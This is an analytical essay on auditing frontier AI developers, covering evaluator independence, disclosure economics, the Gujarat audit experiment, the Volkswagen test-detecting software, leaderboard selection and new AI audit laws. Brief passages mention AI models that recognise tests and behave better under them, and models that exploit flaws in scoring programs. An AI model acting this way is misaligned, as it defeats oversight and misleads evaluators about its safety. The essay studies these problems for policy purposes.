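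The right to describe an evaluation's limits may matter more than it seems. In Dye's model, companies can hide bad news because outsiders don't know whether any news exists. An evaluator can remove that doubt if it is allowed to write that the company withheld a document or that most of the key evidence is missing. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR and Redwood lacked this right in their summer exercise at OpenAI, and said they expected more transparency in future. But readers still can't tell whether a company removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment, so strong and weak results can look alike once redacted.

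Evaluators have accepted less than they asked for. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity, and two months later his organisation agreed to terms that fall well short of the letter's fifth condition. Taking part gives evaluators evidence they could not get elsewhere and a basis for asking for more, but it also makes them reluctant to lose their place. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This problem is separate from the one that arises when companies pay their own auditors. METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which shows that evaluators don't always give in to this pressure. Goodfire is in a more awkward position because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned the idea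 down, and Mowshowitz thinks its assessment looks a lot like contract work.

Public pressure alone would explain much of this history. The pledges came within weeks of the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced its pilots on the day California sued it. Pressure would also explain why the promises were broader than the contracts. Journalists and politicians can easily check whether a company has invited evaluators in, but few will read the rules on attestation. Rivalry may also have contributed to Altman's quick response to Amodei, because once one leading developer had made the promise, people would have noticed if the other stayed silent.

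Pressure explains the earlier steps less well. Four developers opened internal models to METR months before the July attack. Anthropic had been sharing confidential documents since 2025, and METR began its eleven weeks there a month before Amodei's essay. McCandlish says the company started that process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. These companies may have wanted the findings for themselves, or a reputation for candour before they needed one. Mowshowitz maintains that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything in November either. It will be easier to judge the companies' motives when an embedded evaluator reports something seriously damaging and the company has to decide whether to renew the agreement.

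## How does the design of an audit change what developers disclose?

The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted in 2026 let each company choose its own evaluators and remove confidential evidence from their reports. Different terms would change what outsiders learn, and economists have studied several alternatives, mostly in markets unrelated to AI. Outsiders can remain uninformed because a developer refuses an audit or because the audit report is wrong or vague. Some designs persuade more developers to take part and others make the reports more accurate, but these aims often conflict when developers can refuse.

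### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors in most industries work for the company they examine, so those who want more work have a reason to please it. Scholl cites credit-rating agencies as a warning in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies were certified by the government, but they could lose a client immediately, years before they would face any penalty for an inaccurate rating.

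Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI evaluators also sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. In September 2026, California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most such schemes, including a bill introduced in the US House in July, developers would still select and pay the organisation that certifies them.

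The best evidence on this arrangement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Plants, auditors and the regulator all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the readings they reported.

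Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years. The other plants kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
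- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, and repeat measurements showed that 29% of their readings falsely reported a plant as complying. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using better auditors. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the new system's four parts.

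About six months after the last audits, emissions under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than 50% over it.

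Honest auditing didn't lead more plants to submit reports. About 70% did so under either system, even though plants that didn't could be closed. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that some especially dirty plants didn't report under the old system.

Only part of the Gujarat reform would carry over to AI. Two competent laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two evaluators can honestly reach different scores for the same model if one is better at drawing out its capabilities. Random assignment would also be difficult, because it needs a pool of interchangeable auditors and few organisations can evaluate a leading model. Repeat measurements look easier to copy, since a second team could rerun some of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model. But someone would have to require developers to accept this, a role the regulator played in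 Gujarat.

A developer free to choose its evaluator may still prefer a strict one. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, model a company that can submit a new product to a tougher or easier public test before launch. Passing a tough test greatly improves customers' opinion of the product, and a company that can raise its price afterwards gains even more. This reasoning applies best to a developer that is confident of passing and isn't yet well known.

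### Exact scores or a pass mark

An evaluator can publish a developer's score, or only whether the developer met a standard. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows why a certifier without competitors may choose to reveal very little.

Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores on the earlier 0-to-100 scale for a fee of 25. The fee works like the disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model, so only developers that score above twice the fee, or 50, will pay it. Half of the developers pay, which brings in an average of 12.5 across all developers, and no other fee would bring in more.

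Now suppose the certifier sells a certificate to any developer, whatever its score. If customers assume the worst about developers without one, they pay certified developers the average of 50 and uncertified developers nothing. Every developer will then pay almost 50 for a certificate, so the certifier earns four times as much as before, and customers learn nothing. In Lizzeri's model too, the monopoly certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard and captures a large share of the gains from trade.

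Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition between credit-rating agencies had the opposite effect, but those agencies could inflate a bank's rating, while Lizzeri's certifiers can only withhold information.

A certifier's fees can also depend on whether the client likes the result. *How to Sell Hard Information*, a 2020 paper, describes a certifier that wants a dependable income and uses a deliberately imprecise test. It always charges the seller for disclosing the score, but may or may not charge for running the test. An AI evaluator that charged the same way would earn most of its money from developers with scores worth publishing.

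Non-profit evaluators such as METR have less reason to behave like this, but vague results can also suit the companies being evaluated. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who don't know their own quality and can choose the test. In their model, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and a planner acting for society would set a higher pass mark.

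Certification also affects product quality. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) model sellers who choose their quality and find that a certifier gives them a reason to improve it, though they improve it less than they would if buyers had full information. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) describes conditions in which noisy results help a certifier who could take bribes stay credible, and producers then invest more in quality than they would under full disclosure.

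### A duty to publish can discourage testing

Lawmakers who worry about hidden results might require developers to publish the result of every test they run. But Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller that would test its product and disclose the result voluntarily may not test at all once disclosure is compulsory.

Suppose developers don't know their own scores, which are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A test costs 5, and customers can't see who has run one.

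Without a duty to publish, a silent developer looks as if it is hiding a bad result. If all the others test, the unravelling argument reduces the payment for silence to zero. The developer therefore tests too, and expects 50 − 5 = 45. The developers would each save 5 if they all agreed not to test, because customers would then pay every silent developer 50. But any one of them could test in secret, publish a score above 50 and hide a lower one. It would expect

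½ × 50 + ½ × 75 − 5 = 57.5,

so the agreement would collapse.

Now suppose the law requires developers to publish every result, and customers trust that they obey. Customers then know that a silent developer has run no test, so they pay it the average of 50. A developer that tests still expects only 45, so nobody tests, and customers know less than they did without the law.

The example leaves out a developer's other reasons to test, such as finding faults it can fix, so a real duty to publish wouldn't stop all testing. It also leaves out danger thresholds and lawsuits, which give developers more reason not to know what tests would show. Lawmakers could require specific tests as well as publication, so that developers couldn't choose to skip them. But lawmakers can't specify tests for dangers nobody has thought of, and a developer that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to look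 for them.

### Attacking selective disclosure

Regulators and activists can also punish companies that publish only their good results. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) examines this kind of selective reporting on environmental performance. It cites a voluntary US programme that let electric utilities report the results of individual projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions in greenhouse gases while their actual emissions rose. Emissions from utilities outside the programme fell.

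In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and its manager doesn't always learn the outcome. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell a hidden failure from an outcome the manager never learned. An activist looks more closely at companies that report only good news and punishes any it finds hiding bad news.

A simplified example shows why this can lead the better developers to withhold results. Two developers have each passed one safety test and failed another. Customers give a developer 1 point for a pass and nothing for a failure. They expect the first developer, which has a good reputation, to pass 80% of its tests, and the second to pass 20%. If a developer doesn't report a test, customers assume it never ran the test and give it the points they would expect on average, which is 0.8 for the first developer and 0.2 for the second.

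| What the developer reports | Good reputation | Poor reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pass, no penalty | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Only the pass, expected penalty of 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Both results | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, both developers report only the pass. An expected penalty of 0.3 makes the developer with the poor reputation report both results, because it still needs credit for the pass. The developer with the good reputation reports nothing, because a full report would lower customers' opinion of it. In Lyon and Maxwell's full model, more pressure also leads low-performing companies to disclose more but deters high-performing ones from disclosing at all.

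They saw a similar pattern among oil companies. Activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts against global warming, but paid less attention to Exxon, which for years was among the loudest climate change sceptics. Likewise, an AI developer that publishes a long risk report gives critics more to attack than one that publishes a few sentences.

*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) summarises a global study of environmental reporting, which found that scrutiny from civil society was a key factor in how selectively companies disclosed. The study counted a company as selective if it published many unimportant indicators and left out important ones. A company that publishes nothing isn't selective by that definition, so scrutiny could make reporting less selective partly by leading companies to report less.

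Lyon and Maxwell suggest that governments encourage companies to adopt environmental management systems, which give managers more information about their company's environmental performance. If a company with such a system doesn't report a result, outsiders have more reason to suspect that it is withholding one. Similarly, a developer known to run a standard set of dangerous-capability tests on every model would find it harder to leave out a result.

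### Leniency for companies that report themselves

Punishment can also draw out information if a company that confesses pays less than one that gets caught. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount should be. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100 and the authorities catch one violator in five, so a violator expects to pay 20. If the authorities charge slightly less than 20 to those who come forward, violators will confess. The fine still deters violations almost as well, since the expected cost has barely changed, and the authorities don't have to investigate anyone who has confessed. But the offer works only if violators think they might otherwise be caught. If they believe the authorities catch one in a hundred, none will pay more than 1 to confess.

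Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that waives or reduces the punitive part of a penalty for companies that discover a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared these self-reported violations with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor, and more likely to involve a failure to file reports than harmful emissions. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory would suggest.

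Self-reporting can also bring lighter supervision. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) found that facilities that reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later, and warned that some might do so for this reason. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter supervision seemed justified.

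California's suit against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own disclosures, so AI developers may conclude that what they disclose will be used against them. Reducing penalties for prompt reporting could ease that fear. If the EPA's experience is a guide, though, developers would mostly report small faults unless they thought someone else might discover the large ones.

### Insurers who bear the loss

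AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) has republished, proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers pay. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has reason to want an accurate assessment. LawAI also argues that insurers benefit from making their customers safer, because lower risks mean cheaper premiums, more customers and fewer claims. Car insurers, for instance, offer safety training and use devices that monitor driving. Trout, Dattani and Kvist note in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick.

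Insurers could also demand audits even if no law requires them. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, expects some insurers to require independent evaluations before they cover AI developers or businesses that depend heavily on AI. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund his institute, so at least one company in insurance seems to find such audits useful.

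However, insurers that want accurate information may not get it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no way to verify such things. Customers also hesitate to share internal data for fear that the insurer will use it against them in a claim dispute, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. A developer could have the same fear and might be less open with its insurer than with an evaluator who has no claim to contest.

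Even a well-informed insurer might tell the public little beyond the price of the policy. It would also have limited reason to investigate the worst dangers. If a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion catastrophe.

### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that it would backfire if a government instead rewarded auditors for each unsafe developer they catch. In their model, the government can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor decides whether to invest in tools that can detect unsafe behaviour, and AI companies see this choice before deciding how careful to be. Some companies behave safely only if they face a good auditor. The good auditor then has nobody to catch, earns no reward and can't recover its investment, so auditors stop investing and these companies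 stop being careful.

Bova et al. recommend "Vigilant Incentives", under which the government pays every auditor unless it finds evidence that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Suppose good tools cost 1 per audit and the reward is 2. An auditor that buys the tools and whose clients behave safely keeps 1. An auditor that doesn't buy them and whose clients behave unsafely keeps 2, or nothing if the government discovers what it missed. Buying good tools is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of the cases that auditors without them miss. If the reward is 5, the government needs to discover more than a fifth.

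The government must therefore be able to find unsafe behaviour that auditors have missed, as the independent engineers did in Gujarat. Bova et al. acknowledge that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity to do this. They also warn that when a technology's risks are low, effective auditors may slow companies down for little benefit. They assume that audits are compulsory, so their model does not address how to persuade a reluctant developer to take part.

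### Rules that unsafe companies would avoid

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) look for rules that would lead compliant companies to enter a market and non-compliant ones to stay out. The regulator can't inspect the models and sees only how they perform on a limited sample of cases. A company pays a fee to enter, and the price it may charge depends on its test results.

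Suppose the fee is 10, and a company earns 20 if its model passes a test but nothing if it fails. A company whose model has a 40% chance of passing expects to earn 8, which doesn't cover the fee, so it declines the test. A company whose model has an 80% chance expects to earn 16, so it takes the test. The regulator therefore learns something about each model's chance of passing from the company's decision, before running any tests.

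Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the companies perfectly only if no mixture of non-compliant models counts as compliant. (Mathematicians call a set of probability distributions a credal set if it has this property and includes its boundary.) Many natural rules fail this condition. Suppose a diagnostic model must be right in at least 65% of cases for men and 65% for women. One model scores 90% for men and 50% for women, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that picks between them at random for each patient scores 70% for both groups and passes, although it has improved neither model. The regulator could fail every result that such a mixture can produce, but it would then also reject some companies that comply.

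Checklists usually have the same weakness, even if each item has its own suitable rule. This could be a problem for frontier AI, because developers' safety policies cover several dangers with different tests. But Singh and colleagues' experiments used prediction tasks that test fairness and reliance on misleading patterns, and these are much simpler than tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could also get around the scheme without any mixing.

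### When a stricter audit attracts fewer developers

Assigning evaluators at random, penalizing careless ones and repeating measurements make reports more accurate. These measures also make an audit less attractive to a developer with something to hide, which can refuse as long as audits are voluntary. Confidentiality, leniency and a free choice of evaluator make developers more willing to take part, but can leave outsiders with less reliable or less complete information.

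Vague results can increase or reduce what the public learns. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler) finds that a less precise test can tell the market more than a precise one because more sellers get certificates. For example, if a certifier reports only which developers score above 50 on the 0-to-100 scale, those that pass are worth 75 on average and the rest 25. A pass therefore raises a developer's payment by 50, and every developer able to pass will apply as long as taking part costs less than that. If the certifier publishes exact scores instead, only developers that score above twice the cost apply.

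The table shows the share of developers that take part and the average error, meaning the gap between customers' estimate of a score and the true score. If customers had no information, the average error would be 25.

| Cost of taking part | Exact scores: share taking part | Exact scores: average error | Pass mark: share taking part | Pass mark: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 70% | 2.25 | 50% | 12.5 |
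| 30 | 40% | 9 | 50% | 12.5 |
| 40 | 20% | 16 | 50% | 12.5 |

When the cost of taking part is low, customers learn far more from exact scores than from a pass mark. At a cost of 40, most developers would rather stay silent than publish an exact score, and customers learn more from the pass mark. The best design therefore depends on that cost. Measures that protect a developer's secrets lower it, so they may allow evaluators to publish more precise results.

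If the law requires everyone to take part, the certifier no longer needs a vague result to attract applicants. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *Coarse Grades* gives US appliance labels as an example. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label states how much it uses. A pass-or-fail result also hides how narrowly a product passed. That matters little for a refrigerator, but an AI model just below a danger threshold may need safeguards soon.

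Evaluators could avoid some of the conflict by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety, typically publish a pass and keep the exact results confidential. An AI evaluator could publish only whether a model passed and give the exact scores to a regulator. The regulator could then act if the model only narrowly passed, without the developer's rivals learning how capable it is. The developer would still have to trust the regulator with a result that could lead to new restrictions.

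## What can a developer still hide when audits are required?

A law can require a developer to accept audits, but the developer will still know its models far better than any auditor does. It knows which saved version is the most capable, which tests went badly and which systems nobody outside the company has heard of. How much it can use that knowledge to hide things from auditors depends on the law.

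### What the laws demand

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search early and find nobody suitable. They send a full report on each model to the European Commission and, where necessary, publish a summary without sensitive commercial information.

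Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test a model itself or choose independent experts to do so, but only if the documents are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk.

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of AI developers. The main duties in its law, SB 315, apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Each company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of such models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell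 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report, according to a guide from the technology distributor Carahsoft.

California's two laws of September 2026 regulate auditors but don't make developers use them. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire one. Designated organizations must report each year on their methods and funding, but they don't have to report what they found. The law does give developers one reason to volunteer, because in a lawsuit over harm from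 an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Starting in January 2029, the other law, AB 1405, bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

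The most demanding rules are in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would require an annual audit of large developers. The largest, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also need continuing assessment by a federally licensed organization. Unlike the White House accord, the bill includes penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day.

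The bill is not law, and its terms are changing. The original would have barred states from adding their own audit requirements. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in place, but its full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that two of the three speakers at a December debate doubted a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year.

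| Law | Who is covered | Who picks the auditor | What must be published |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk | The developer, though the Commission can also appoint experts | A summary, where necessary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors only | The developer, if it wants an audit | Information about auditors, not their findings |
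| FRONTIER Act bill, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act bill, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | The developer, from a list of licensed organizations | A summary and a redacted report |

In every row, the developer normally picks its own auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said in the December debate that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors. Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

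### A standard the developer writes

According to DLA Piper (2026), an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the part of the law about safety frameworks, which are developers' own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides most of the commitments in it. Skadden describes a somewhat wider audit that also covers the developer's internal controls and its other duties under the law.

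A cautious developer can do worse in such an audit than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model before its staff may use it, but misses one in twenty. Another promises one round of tests a year and carries it out. The auditor reports a failure at the first and full compliance at the second, although the first tested far more. A developer that expects an audit therefore has reason to promise less.

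The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has the same weakness, although federal officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The licensed assessors of the largest developers would have to answer a harder question, whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. They would use their own tests, which the government would approve when licensing them. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives assessors a reason to search thoroughly for problems, much like the penalties for missed violations that Bova et al. recommend. The incentive is weaker than it could be because licensed assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct.

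### What is left to the developer

Even a strict legal standard applies only to the models that an auditor sees. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to outsiders, so a model used only by the company's own staff and agents would need no public report. The bill partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the government confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Licensed assessors would also have to examine internal use.

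Illinois requires frameworks to address the risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so auditors have some basis for asking about it. The EU's position is less clear. The AI Act applies to models placed on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to speed up its own research.

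A developer can also schedule an audit for after it has fixed known faults and before it begins a risky training run. An annual audit may describe systems that nobody uses any more, since a developer can release several new models in a year. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid.

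The developer has perhaps the most freedom in elicitation. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. An evaluator that allows one attempt reports a success rate of 20%. An evaluator that allows ten, and counts the task as done if any of them works, reports

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

With a danger threshold of 50%, the same model is well below the line when given one attempt and far above it when given ten, and neither evaluator has lied. Ten attempts is the better test if a criminal could keep trying unnoticed, but one is better if a single failure would expose the attack. The EU code asks signatories to match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, but the developer is usually the first to decide what is realistic.

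A developer can also choose which results to report. The FRONTIER Act would require it to publish every catastrophic-risk assessment conducted under the developer's own framework, along with the outcome, but an informal test that staff abandoned after seeing bad results might not count. The bill would also forbid developers from knowingly conveying "a false impression" in these reports, which could cover a misleading selection of true results. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a developer left something out in bad faith.

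### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen passed compulsory emissions tests for years with cars that broke the limits on the road. Its diesel cars contained software that used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and reduced them the rest of the time. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Almost half a million cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

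Volkswagen's diesel cars passed regulators' laboratory tests because their software could recognise the published test procedure and reduce emissions while it was running. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions were much higher on ordinary roads, where they drove the cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The company blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using the software only after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

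Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. A developer could therefore in good faith present a model that seems safer than it is. As with the cars, evaluators need tests that the model can't tell from ordinary use, and they need to compare the results with records of its behaviour outside tests.

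### The best of twenty-seven chatbots

A developer can run a test honestly and still choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard then run by LMArena, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few developers could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

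If all 27 variants were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 20 points above the variants' true level. A developer with a single entry gets no such boost. The actual variants also differ, so the winner may be the one Arena voters like best rather than the most capable one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found unequal access to data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can train on this data to do better on the leaderboard. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticised.

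LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. It told TechCrunch that it invited every developer to submit models, and that the treatment was not unfair just because one developer chose to submit more tests than another. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models made no sense, because nobody else could check them. That answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about selection, since LMArena could publish how many variants a developer had tried without naming or scoring any of them. Luck matters less if the final score counts only votes cast after release, but a variant tuned to voters' tastes keeps its advantage.

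In April 2025 Meta advertised the second-place LMArena score of an experimental Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta had not followed its policy in the way LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and updated its policies to require reproducible evaluations. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared, LMArena promised a new method for deciding how often to show each model to users, but rejected the proposal to publish the scores of all private variants.

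### One model with three time horizons

A result can also vary widely when nobody is trying to make the model look good. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's work. In working time, that ranges from about a day and a half to more than six weeks.

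Part of the reason is how evaluators calculate a time horizon. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. When a model still succeeds on many of the longest tasks, the curve is nearly flat there, so a few more successes raise the estimate a lot. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and did not regard these figures as robust.

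A model's score depends partly on the scoring rules. An evaluator must decide, for instance, how to count a task when the model exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. The model scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluator discards the tasks where it cheated. Each rule is defensible. A customer wants to know how often the model does the work properly, while someone worried about hacking may see the exploits as a sign of skill.

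METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with the same data could give the lowest to a regulator and the highest to investors, and defend both. Agreeing on the scoring rule before the test prevents this. CAISI similarly chose its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results. Where several rules are reasonable, an auditor can insist on seeing the results under each one.

### Which remedies would work

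Access to internal records is the most direct remedy. An auditor who can see a log of every training run and test can find undisclosed models and unpublished results. Illinois auditors must get all materials that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The FRONTIER Act has a similar rule, and its licensed assessors would have to describe any material limit on their access. However, the auditor has to know roughly what to ask for, and a company with an undisclosed model will interpret "reasonably necessary" more narrowly than the auditor looking for it. The surest check is to compare the developer's total computing power with the work it has disclosed, but Brundage and colleagues think audits at that level are not yet feasible.

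Signed statements make lying riskier. Under the FRONTIER Act, the licensed assessor's lead partner would certify that a report is accurate and omits nothing material. California's AB 1405 also requires a signed statement, but only that the audit followed the law's procedures. An auditor can't honestly vouch for systems it never saw, so it would be more useful for a senior executive at the developer to sign a statement that the auditor had received a complete list of models, tests and results. Such assurances don't always prevent cheating. Volkswagen cheated even though it had assured regulators that its cars complied, but the false statements later helped prosecutors, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties. A signature also does little when a developer believes a low score that resulted from its own weak elicitation.

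Staff can reveal what the records leave out if they can talk safely. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Employees can also use the state attorney general's hotline, which matters when the directors are part of the problem. Neither channel guarantees a private conversation with an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors access to personnel, but a company could interpret that as access only to people it has selected, which is what OpenAI's agreement with Apollo provides. In a team of ten, even an anonymous complaint may be easy to trace. Interviews are probably most useful when the auditor chooses people from a full staff list and speaks to enough of them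 that nobody can tell who said what.

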